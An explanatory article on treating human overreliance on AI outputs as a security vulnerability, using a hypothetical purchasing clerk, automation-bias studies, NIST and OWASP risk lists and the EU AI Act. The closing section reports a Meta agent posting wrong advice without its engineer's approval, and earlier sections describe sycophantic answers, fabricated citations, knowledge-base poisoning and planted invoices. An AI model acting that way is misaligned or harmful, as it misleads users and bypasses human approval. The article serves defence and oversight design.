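# Treating human overtrust in AI outputs as a security vulnerability

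## Overtrust, automation bias and the security terms used to analyse them

Overtrust in an AI system is the belief that the system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. People who overtrust a system tend to accept outputs they should question, which has led to court sanctions in law, worse diagnoses in medicine and exposed data in software. Researchers have studied the problem since at least the early 1990s, when they looked at autopilots and electronic checklists. Most remedies have come from design and training. A security analyst instead treats people's readiness to accept wrong outputs as a weakness through which harm can reach an organisation, and asks how large that weakness is and what would limit the damage.

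A hypothetical case introduces the terms. Maria works in a manufacturer's purchasing department, and her manager wants a page on how long the firm must keep its supplier contracts. She asks an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of writing. The assistant replies in three tidy sentences that the period is seven years, and it cites a regulation by name and section number. Maria pastes the reply into the draft policy. Her manager skims the page and approves it, and in the spring the firm shreds every contract older than seven years. The cited regulation does not exist, and the firm should have kept the contracts for ten years.

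The made-up regulation is a fabricated output (often called a hallucination), meaning content that an AI system invents and presents as fact. Maria's belief that the assistant could handle legal questions unchecked was overtrust. Acting on its answer was overreliance, which means acting on a wrong AI output when a reasonable check would have caught the error. Whether a check is reasonable depends on its verification cost, the time and effort it takes. Looking up the section number in a public database of legislation would have taken her perhaps five minutes. If the only possible check had been a day with a specialist lawyer, it would be much less clear that she had done anything wrong.

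The opposite mistake is under-reliance, the rejection of an AI output that is right. Suppose the assistant had correctly given ten years, and Maria, whom it had misled before, ignored the answer and guessed seven. The same contracts would be shredded.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research into trust between people as well as trust in machines, separates trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. The review connects the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

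Factors other than trust also affect that chain. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the machine. Maria might paste in the answer without trusting it much, because the page is due at five. An employer who surveyed staff about their trust in AI would learn little about how often they do this.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. They also define two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person's trust has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments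 or to the system as a whole.

For AI assistants, specificity may matter most. Maria's assistant could be excellent at rewriting an email and poor at citing regulations. If she trusts it equally for both, her trust will be too low for the emails or too high for the regulations, and possibly both. Telling her to trust the assistant less would reduce her overtrust in its citations but increase her undertrust in its emails. Calibrated trust in the full sense varies with the system's actual reliability on each kind of task.

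### Automation bias

Research on how trust in automation goes wrong developed around aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, divided the failures into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people left doing the rest of it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

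Lee and See give an example of each of the first two. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing evidence oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early demonstration, a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

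*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a later study of pilots in computerised cockpits, described two kinds of error that follow from using automated cues as a shortcut. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid advised it, and an omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. Maria's use of the seven-year figure is a commission error. If the reply also didn't mention that the firm must keep any contract under dispute, and Maria never thought to ask, that is an omission error, which is probably harder to notice afterwards.

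People watching dials miss things even without an automated aid, so omission errors may not result from automation. Skitka tested this directly in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates completed eight trials of a simplified flight program, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and displayed a wrong directive for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

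Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23% of them followed all six. So the aid led participants to make errors they would not have made without it.

The students with the aid still did better overall in the experiment, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error but added more of another, and any proposal to curb reliance on AI has to account for that tradeoff. The students also followed the aid's mistakes even though, on average, they underestimated its accuracy. When Skitka asked them afterwards how often the aid had been right, their average estimates were about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving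 correct directives, while the true figure was 94% for each.

That looks like overreliance without overtrust. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the students gave their estimates only after seeing the aid fail, and an average can hide some people who rated it too highly. The students were also working for course credit with nothing at stake. But the result fits Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour, and is a good reason to measure what people do with wrong outputs instead of asking how much they trust the machine. The twelve faulty events were in effect seeded errors, which are known mistakes deliberately placed among normal outputs to test whether people catch them. An employer could seed errors in the outputs of Maria's assistant in the same way.

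Skitka's second study tested ways to reduce commission and omission errors among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either type of error, and neither did telling participants that they must verify every directive or putting the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained both types of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. The result for pairs is relevant to Maria's manager, whose approval was supposed to be a second check. Skitka's co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring, which is a reasonable stand-in for dealing with a full inbox.

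Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations for this behaviour in the literature. One is that people use the aid's cue as a mental shortcut to save the effort of looking. The other is that they defer to the machine because they overestimate its judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, or reduced attention to the automated task, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They reported it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

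The two explanations correspond to two forms of the bias. In what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, a person never consults contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Maria showed the weak form because she never searched for the regulation. If she had searched, found nothing, and decided that the assistant must know better, she would have shown the strong form. Quicker checks might well have helped her, but they would do little for someone who looks and still defers to the assistant.

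Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as either form of automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, and they are inclined to exclude mistakes made under an unreasonable workload too. The evidence requirement is easy to meet in a cockpit but less so with a chatbot.

### Why errors in fluent text are hard to catch

Skitka's students could check every wrong directive against an accurate gauge a few inches away, but Maria had only the text. To find contrary evidence, she would have had to work out which part of the reply needed checking, decide where to look, and leave the page she was writing.

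The text of an answer also gives little help in deciding when to check it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. Citations and orderly structure make the text look expert, so readers can easily mistake polish for accuracy. A colleague's hesitation gives some warning that an answer is doubtful, but models do not yet express uncertainty reliably. Many models are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. If Maria had asked "It's seven years, isn't it?", an agreeable reply would have felt like confirmation.

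Unlike a gauge's red-zone warning, an answer can also be partly right. A page of advice may contain nine true statements and one false one, and checking the first few will if anything make the reader more confident in the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn of an illusion of universal competence, because one assistant will answer questions on any subject. Maria's trust, built over months of good emails, carried over to a regulation, where it had no basis. This is Lee and See's problem of specificity, in a tool with no visible boundaries between its functions.

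Sánchez (2026) identifies another difference in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. A laboratory analyser gives a doctor data to interpret, while current AI systems supply the interpretation. Someone who reads the conclusion first may never form an independent view to compare it with. Under calibrated reliance, as Sánchez describes it, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. He presents this as one end of a continuum, not as an observed type of doctor.

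A more accurate model does not necessarily make it easier to keep checking its answers. Suppose each check takes Maria five minutes and always succeeds. If one answer in ten is wrong, she finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking on average. If one in fifty is wrong, she needs more than four hours to find one, and spends nearly all of that time confirming correct answers. Most people would stop checking, which is reasonable for trivial questions. Whether Maria should continue depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, which security analysis is designed to assess.

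### The security terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms drawn from its own and other agencies' publications. Its entry for *vulnerability* gives more than a dozen definitions. The most common describe a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat could exploit "or trigger". Several explicitly include accidental triggering. Under these definitions, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, including its people and procedures, that can lead to harm by accident or attack. Maria's firm had one, although nobody attacked it. Some narrower definitions cover only software flaws, which would exclude her case. Others cover only weaknesses that lead to a breach of security policy, which might exclude it.

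A threat is anything that might trigger the weakness. One definition NIST collects is any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation's operations, and the agency's 2012 guide to risk assessment lists human and machine errors alongside deliberate attacks. The threat to Maria's firm was an accidental fabrication, but it could also have been an outsider who planted a false retention period on a web page for AI assistants to read. Her habit of pasting without checking would expose the firm to both. NIST's guide describes risk as typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

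NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system or a piece of data. The resulting threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, from what or whom, and by what paths harm could occur. Maria's firm wants to protect its contracts, and the path runs from the assistant's reply, through the draft and the manager's approval, to the shredder.

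The points to look for along such a path are trust boundaries, where information passes from a less trusted source to a place where someone or something acts on it. In ordinary software, text from a public web form crosses a trust boundary when it enters a company's database, and programmers know to validate it there. Maria's copy and paste was also a trust boundary, though nothing marked it as one. The sentence was plainly a machine's output in the chat window, but once it was in the policy it read as the firm's own statement of the law, and her manager had no way to tell that a machine had written it.

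A control is a measure that prevents a harm, detects it or limits its damage. The firm could refuse any legal citation that lacks a working link to the statute, or have someone audit a sample of policies each quarter. It could also keep scans of shredded contracts for some years. This would not reduce overreliance, but it would make this instance of it far less damaging.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls have worked as well as they do in practice, which is often less well than they look on paper. Suppose the purchasing department takes 200 answers a year from the assistant, 2% of them are wrong, and the manager's review catches half of the wrong ones. Two wrong answers a year still get through. If the manager only skims, the number is closer to four, even though the firm's written procedure is the same.

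Under NIST's guide, organisational vulnerabilities can lie in governance structures and business processes as well as in information systems. This view fits the case better than one that locates the vulnerability only in Maria or the model. The assistant gave a citation with no link to a source. Maria had a deadline and would have got no credit for checking. The approval step did not require anyone to open the regulation, and shredding cannot be undone. Changing any one of these conditions might have saved the contracts. Another employee in Maria's position would quite likely have done the same.

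None of this clears Maria of responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias plausibly involves negligence, and that it may be a moral failure when the stakes are high. The firm may be entitled to reprimand her. But if it does only that, the next person to ask the assistant about retention periods will use the same tool under the same deadline, and the same manager will skim the page.

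## Deciding when overtrust is a security problem

After losing its contracts, Maria's firm has to decide who is responsible for dealing with the loss. It could ask the assistant's supplier for a better interface, have an engineer redesign the approval procedure, discipline Maria, or hand the matter to its security team. A firm should often combine these responses, but each starts from a different question and gives the work to different people.

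### Four ways to handle the same failure

| Approach | Main question | What to measure | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Does the interface help people notice an answer that needs checking? | How often and how quickly users spot wrong answers under each design | Product designers and developers |
| Safety engineering | Which combinations of error and circumstance lead to harm? | How often each step fails, and what share of errors each safeguard catches | The engineers and managers who own the process |
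| Professional duty | Did the person who signed take reasonable care? | Conduct in the individual case, against the profession's standard | The signer, and whoever enforces the standard |
| Security | If someone accepts a wrong answer, by accident or through an attack, how far can the damage spread? | What a wrong answer can set off, and how many deliberate test errors get through | Security staff and the owners of systems and permissions |

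An interface designer would start with Maria's screen, where the citation had no link. The designer might add one, then compare how many users notice a false section number with and without it. Adding the link would take little work, and it would help anyone who skips a five-minute check but would make a ten-second one. It would do little to counter strong automation bias, and it wouldn't help Maria's manager, who never saw the chat window.

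A safety engineer would start with the hazard, which is that the firm shreds a contract it must still keep, and work backwards. For that to happen, the assistant must give a wrong period, Maria must accept it, her manager must approve it, and nobody must have kept a copy. The engineer estimates how often each step fails and looks for the easiest place to break the sequence. If the manager's review lets two wrong answers a year through, a second review that caught half of those would cut the number to one. But that estimate holds only if the two reviews fail independently. Two people who both skim because the text looks expert will tend to miss the same errors. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, so a second reviewer may catch fewer errors than the engineer expects.

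Under professional duty, the person who signs the work is responsible for it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who cited invented cases in their filings. The signer is often the only person with the knowledge to check, and the prospect of a penalty gives them a reason to do it. But the inquiry starts after the harm and concerns a single case, so a disciplinary panel doesn't learn how many other people accepted a wrong answer that week without being harmed. Maria also doesn't belong to a profession, so no professional body has set a standard for the care she owed.

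The security approach assumes that the failure will happen. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks to help developers decide what to fix first. When OWASP (2026) announced its latest list for language model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what such systems can access, decide and do. Wilson was talking about models, but treating overtrust as a vulnerability means assuming that the people who read the output will sometimes fail or be fooled too. An analyst at Maria's firm would spend less time on why Maria believed the assistant than on why one unverified sentence could start the shredder.

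Published advice tends to mix the approaches. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells organisations to link AI answers to their sources, which is interface design. It also tells them to stop unchecked AI output from triggering payments, emails or changes to security settings, which is containment.

Safety engineers and security analysts both expect things to go wrong. The main difference is that security analysts deal with failures someone has chosen. Suppose a firm uses *n* answers a year, a share *e* are wrong, reviewers miss a share *m* of those, and each missed error costs *L* on average. The expected yearly loss is *n × e × m × L*. With 200 answers, 2% wrong, half of those missed and $5,000 lost each time, the loss is $10,000. These averages are a poor guide to the damage from an attack, because someone who can plant text where the assistant will read it can pick the question,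 pick an error that the reviewer is likely to miss, and target the most expensive decision. A more accurate model lowers *e* for ordinary questions, but it does not necessarily make the planted answer less likely to get through.

### How security bodies have classified overtrust

OWASP has changed its view of where the weakness lies. The ninth of ten entries in its 2023 list for language model applications was "Overreliance" (*LLM09*), which covered people or systems that trust wrong output "without oversight or confirmation". OWASP attributed some of the harm to systems that lack proper checks and balances. In one of its examples, a malicious actor feeds misleading information to a news organisation that relies on a model to write its articles. In another, a development team adopts insecure code that a model suggested, with no attacker involved.

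OWASP's 2025 list replaced its overreliance entry with *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which describes false but credible output as the "core vulnerability" and overreliance as only "a related issue" that makes the impact worse. This moved the weakness from the person who believes the answer to the model that produces it. The entry still covers accidents. In one of its two scenarios, a company deploys an inaccurate chatbot for medical diagnosis, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court, all without an attacker.

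In August 2026 OWASP raised Misinformation from ninth place to seventh in its LLM Top 10 and broadened the definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the category now covers wrong or unsupported information that looks credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks). OWASP's recommended measures include a "claim-check-act" pattern, which the security firm Citadelo describes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The system generates a claim and acts on it in separate steps, and verifies the claim in between. This places the weakness at the trust boundary, the point where a person or program accepts the model's output.

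OWASP also changed its ranking method, which had relied only on practitioners' judgement in earlier editions. For 2026, it added records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that classifiers identified 6,639 of the records, or 86%, as detailed enough to sort. The practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data could still move an entry when it differed sharply from the vote.

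The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), voters put it near the bottom of the list, while the incident record put it near the top. Voters ranked prompt injection, in which crafted input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which organisations defend heavily against injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but it means a low count can indicate either a small risk or a well-defended one.

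In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io concludes that practitioners think mostly about attackers, while the most expensive failures involve none. The ranking cannot support "most expensive", because it is based on the number of incidents, not their cost. A different mix of databases might also have produced a different order. A vulnerability database mainly records software flaws, and a wrong answer that somebody believed rarely qualifies as one, so many of the misinformation cases probably came from the AI-harm database. The 2026 entry also includes wrong answers that pass straight into other software, so its rise does not measure how often people overtrust AI. It does seem safe to conclude that wrong answers appear in recorded incidents much more than security practitioners expected.

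In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), which has a dedicated entry on human trust called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. The entry describes confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. The list names a specific case for six of its ten entries, but not for this one.

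NIST did not treat overtrust as a security matter in its 2024 profile of generative AI (AI 600-1), although NIST's glossary allows for a vulnerability that is triggered accidentally. The profile lists twelve risks and places automation bias and over-reliance under "Human-AI Configuration", separate from "Information Security". It also links each risk to the characteristics of trustworthy AI that the risk bears on, and it links Human-AI Configuration to six of the seven, leaving out only "Secure and Resilient".

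One advantage of NIST's category over OWASP's lists is that it includes experts who are needlessly averse to AI and so lose its benefits. A team that works only from a list of security risks will count the harm from overtrust but may push its staff into under-reliance without noticing.

European Union law treats automation bias as a problem of human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

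Awareness alone seems to be a weak safeguard, since Skitka's attempts to instruct and train her students were largely unsuccessful. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it examines how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce. The two-person rule is closer to a security control because it blocks the action regardless of what the first overseer believes. Skitka's result for pairs is not direct evidence against the rule, because her pairs worked together and the Act requires separate verification.

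None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Maria's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

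### Objections to the security label

If nobody attacked Maria's firm, calling its weakness a vulnerability may only make ordinary error sound more alarming. The term fits the definition in NIST's glossary, but that doesn't mean using it helps anyone. A security team that treated every human mistake as a vulnerability would have little time to deal with attackers.

Calling overtrust a security problem is useful when it changes what people do. For example, coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In a scenario from OWASP's 2025 entry, attackers find out which invented names come up most often, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for developers to install them. A team that treated invented names purely as a quality problem could easily overlook that they give attackers a way into the company once someone registers them.

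The objection mostly succeeds where no outsider could predict or influence the error. All that remains of the security approach then is the habit of assuming failure and limiting the damage, which safety engineers share. It matters little whether security or safety engineers do this work, as long as someone does.

Another worry is that calling overtrust a "vulnerability" will lead people to treat Maria herself as the flaw. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse examined this attitude in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, a 1999 study of workplace passwords based on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews. They traced much of employees' apparent carelessness, such as choosing weak passwords and writing them down, to security departments that demanded many passwords and frequent changes but explained little about the threats. Maria's employer likewise set her a deadline and gave her no credit for checking.

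The firm can guard against this by describing the vulnerability in a way that would still be true if someone else held her job. For example, it can write "a policy can take effect without anyone opening the law it cites" rather than "purchasing staff are too trusting." The first description also suggests a fix, since an approval procedure is easier to change than people's temperaments. A firm that tests its staff with seeded errors will still have a list of the people who missed them, and a manager may be tempted to use it against them. If the firm wants staff to behave normally during these tests, it should report the results by procedure and leave out names.

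People may also have good reason to ignore advice to check. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a rational choice, because the effort of following it is worth more than the losses it prevents. He calculated that if users spent even one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, the time spent would be worth about a hundred times all the money lost to phishing. The same comparison applies to advice to verify AI output. An office worker who gets 30 answers a day and spends five minutes checking each one would spend two and a half hours checking. A disclaimer beneath every answer doesn't help the worker choose which ones to check.

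Herley's argument is probably right about most answers, but a firm can still look for the exceptions. A check is worth making when *p × d × L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would detect the error, *L* the loss from an undetected error, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, a check finds 90% of errors, and five minutes of Maria's time costs $4. Checking then pays only if an undetected error would cost more than about $222. An error in a reworded email would cost far less than that, but an error in a retention period that governs every contract in the building would cost far more.

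Maria spends the five minutes but the firm bears the loss, so a check that is clearly worthwhile for the firm may not be worthwhile for her. Telling her to verify everything does not change that. The firm instead has to give her the time, make the check quicker, or have someone else do it.

Adding another approval step may not help either. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that most security professionals will respond to advice to contain damage by adding another gate or approval step. He was speaking of controls on AI agents, but the concern is relevant to Maria's firm, which already had an approval step in which her manager skimmed the page.

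### A decision procedure

A firm should apply the procedure to each use of the assistant separately, because the same tool may be trustworthy for emails but not for legal work.

1. Estimate the worst plausible harm from a single accepted error, and who would bear it. If nobody stands to lose more than an hour's work, improve the interface and stop there. Harm to patients, customers or other outsiders should weigh more heavily, since they usually have no chance to check the answer.

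2. Compare how soon someone would notice the error with how soon the harm would become permanent. A wrong figure in a draft budget usually comes to light while there is still time to fix it. Shredded contracts and leaked data are beyond repair by the time anyone notices. If the harm is likely to come first, the firm needs a barrier before the action, because an audit afterwards will be too late.

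3. Work out the verification cost and who pays it. If a check takes seconds, a working link or a compulsory lookup may be enough. If it takes a day, people under pressure will skip it whatever the policy requires, and the firm should limit what an unchecked answer can set off.

4. Ask who could gain from a wrong answer, and whether they can either predict the assistant's mistakes or write to something it reads, such as a web page, an uploaded file or an inbox. If someone has both the motive and the means, a low error rate in ordinary use is no reassurance.

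The security approach is rarely worth the effort unless the stakes are serious. When they are, the security team should lead if an attacker has a motive and a way in. Containment is also needed when harm would be irreversible and people can't easily check for it, even if there is no known attacker, though a safety engineer may be better placed to design the containment. Professional duty can be the main safeguard if a qualified person can check the answer with reasonable effort before anything irreversible happens and the employer allows time for the check.

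Suppose Maria's department uses the assistant for three jobs. The first is rewording emails, which needs only a decent interface. The second is answering questions about retention periods, which needs a compulsory lookup and a delay before shredding. An attack is unlikely, but the harm is permanent, and the department can't rely on Maria to make a five-minute check she has little reason to make. The third is reading suppliers' invoices from the inbox and filling in payment forms. Anyone can email a false invoice with their own bank details, the gain is immediate, and the money is hard to recover. The security team should be responsible for this job, and might block payments to any new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

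These answers can go out of date without anyone at the firm deciding to take a new risk. If the assistant's supplier adds web browsing, outsiders gain a way to influence what it tells Maria about retention periods. If the firm then connects the assistant to the records system so that it can schedule the shredding itself, the manager's approval step may disappear. Either change is a reason to go through the procedure again.

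## Drawing up a threat model of a person who relies on AI

Two of the assistant's jobs in Maria's department, answering questions about retention periods and filling in payment forms from suppliers' invoices, need more than a better interface. For each, the firm needs a threat model that includes the person relying on the assistant. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that security teams already use for software. The analyst maps the system and what it protects, lists the threats, chooses countermeasures, and checks the results for anything missed. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied this method to people who oversee AI systems. They drew the overseer as a part of the system that receives data and outputs decisions.

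Their list of threats comes from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE works well for a criminal who steals an overseer's password, but it has no entry for an assistant that gets a regulation wrong without an attacker's involvement, which is what happened to Maria. The procedure below keeps the map and the boundaries but replaces the STRIDE list with a search for anything that could put a wrong output in front of a person or lead the person to accept it.

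### The procedure

In the invoice job, the assistant reads emails from a shared inbox and fills in a payment form, which Maria approves.

1. Name the decision and what it protects. The entry should be an action, such as "pay this amount into this account", and not just "the AI assistant". The obvious thing to protect here is the money. Ditz and colleagues also count four conditions of effective oversight as assets. The overseer must understand the system well enough, have the power to change the outcome, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Anything that wears these down is then a threat in its own right. If the firm doubles the number of forms Maria handles and she ends up too tired to judge them, that belongs in the threat model.

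2. Draw the path from the source material through the model and the screen to the user and the action. An invoice travels from the supplier's email to the inbox, the assistant, the form, Maria and the bank. The screen needs its own place on the path because it can drop information. If the form displays the amount and the account number but not the sender's address, Maria can't notice a strange sender, however careful she is. Where the user asks questions, the path also needs an arrow running back to the model, since the wording of a question affects the answer.

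3. Mark the trust boundaries. The invoice path has at least three, where the email enters the assistant, where the form reaches Maria, and where her approval reaches the bank. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of the risks of building software by describing it to an AI agent, warn that such an agent crosses several boundaries in a single task, so bad data that gets past one often passes the next as trusted. A false account number in an email becomes a field in the firm's own form, and then an approved payment. nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the model itself as a potential threat actor. On that view the form is untrusted even when the email was genuine.

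4. List what could put a wrong output on the path. The assistant might misread a digit, or the supplier might have sent old bank details by mistake. Maria might have asked "This is the usual account, isn't it?" and received an agreeable yes. A fraudster might have written the invoice.

5. List what makes the user accept it. The entries should be conditions of the work, such as sixty forms to approve before lunch, months without an error, or no supplier record open beside the form. The user's own skill also belongs here. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against joint human-AI decisions, varied the parameters of a mathematical model of such decisions. The system became more vulnerable as the user accepted AI outputs more readily, and the user's accuracy had a stronger influence than the AI's. The direction of these results is probably more reliable than their size, but they suggest that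 a new clerk who has never seen the suppliers' details is a weaker safeguard than Maria. Nor is it enough that the user knows a reliable check exists: all but one of Skitka's students with the automated aid followed at least one wrong directive.

6. Note who could catch the error later, and how far the harm spreads first. For each person, write down what they would see and when. The accountant who reconciles the books at the end of the month will see the right supplier's name beside the right amount. The supplier will notice the missing money, but perhaps only after thirty days, when it has long since left the fraudster's account. More autonomy for the AI system tends to delay the first look. Jha and colleagues observe that when a person reviews only a coding agent's finished work, a flaw can reach systems that other people share before anyone has checked it.

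### Where a wrong output comes from

A model error can occur without an outside cause. Jha and colleagues explain that a model can write insecure code with no adversary involved, because its training rewards code that runs and does what the user literally asked for, and users usually don't state their security requirements. The made-up regulation in Maria's case was also a model error. Comparing the output with a sound source will normally expose this kind of error.

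Checking an answer against its source can make things worse when the source is bad. Suppose the firm's intranet still holds an outdated retention schedule from 2015. The assistant quotes it accurately and gives a working link. Maria, who now checks sources, clicks the link and finds the same seven-year period, which makes her more confident in an error. She needed a source that someone keeps up to date.

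When a user asks a leading question that contains an error, a sycophantic model repeats the error in its answer. If Maria then forwards the answer without the question, her manager will see that the model agrees with her but not that her question prompted the agreement.

An attacker can exploit any of these weaknesses, and can also choose which answer will be wrong. Jha and colleagues cite an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who added five crafted texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions and succeeded nearly every time. This threat model excludes scams in which AI deceives someone who is not relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded such scams, including voice cloning, when they instructed a language model to sort incident reports. The firm still needs a defence against a caller who imitates a supplier's voice, but that attack doesn't exploit Maria's trust in her assistant.

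These causes are often hard to tell apart afterwards. A coding agent that reads poisoned documentation may write a faulty login check that looks like any other defect. According to Jha and colleagues, detection methods can't reliably separate a planted insecure pattern from an outdated one. It therefore helps to know which controls depend on the cause, and the table gives a judgement for typical cases.

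| Control | Model error | Bad source material | Leading question | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file | Works | Works | Works | Works unless the attacker also controls the number |
| Cap or delay what an unchecked output can set off | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Link each claim to its source | Usually works if the user opens the link | Fails | Works if the source contradicts the answer | Fails if the attacker wrote the source |
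| Ask again in neutral words | Sometimes works | Fails | Usually works | Rarely works |
| Scan incoming documents for hidden instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works if the scan recognises the attack |
| Block a fraudulent sender | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works once someone has identified the sender |

The phone call and the cap work even when nobody knows why the output is wrong. Scanning and blocking depend on recognising an attack, which is difficult when it is written in ordinary language. Jha and colleagues point out that a defence against hidden instructions has to distinguish instructions from information, and software documentation is full of legitimate instructions. An alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the component that plans actions, which limits the consequences even when nobody spots the attack. Researchers have tested this mainly on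 general tasks, not on software projects.

Controls that ignore the cause slow down correct outputs too. If the firm had to phone every supplier before every payment, it would soon stop calling. Restricting the calls to new or changed accounts keeps most of the protection. Blocking a known fraudster is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

A list of threats can hide a gap of this kind. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes an entry called *Model Overreliance* in its list of generative AI threats. The entry describes people accepting inaccurate output without proper validation, but the only related control it lists is filtering and sanitising the model's output. A filter might catch malicious code or a leaked password, but it would have let Maria's seven years through because the sentence was well formed.

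### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report. The employee who had asked the question followed the agent's advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

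Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale, and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. The agent had only given advice and had not changed any systems itself.

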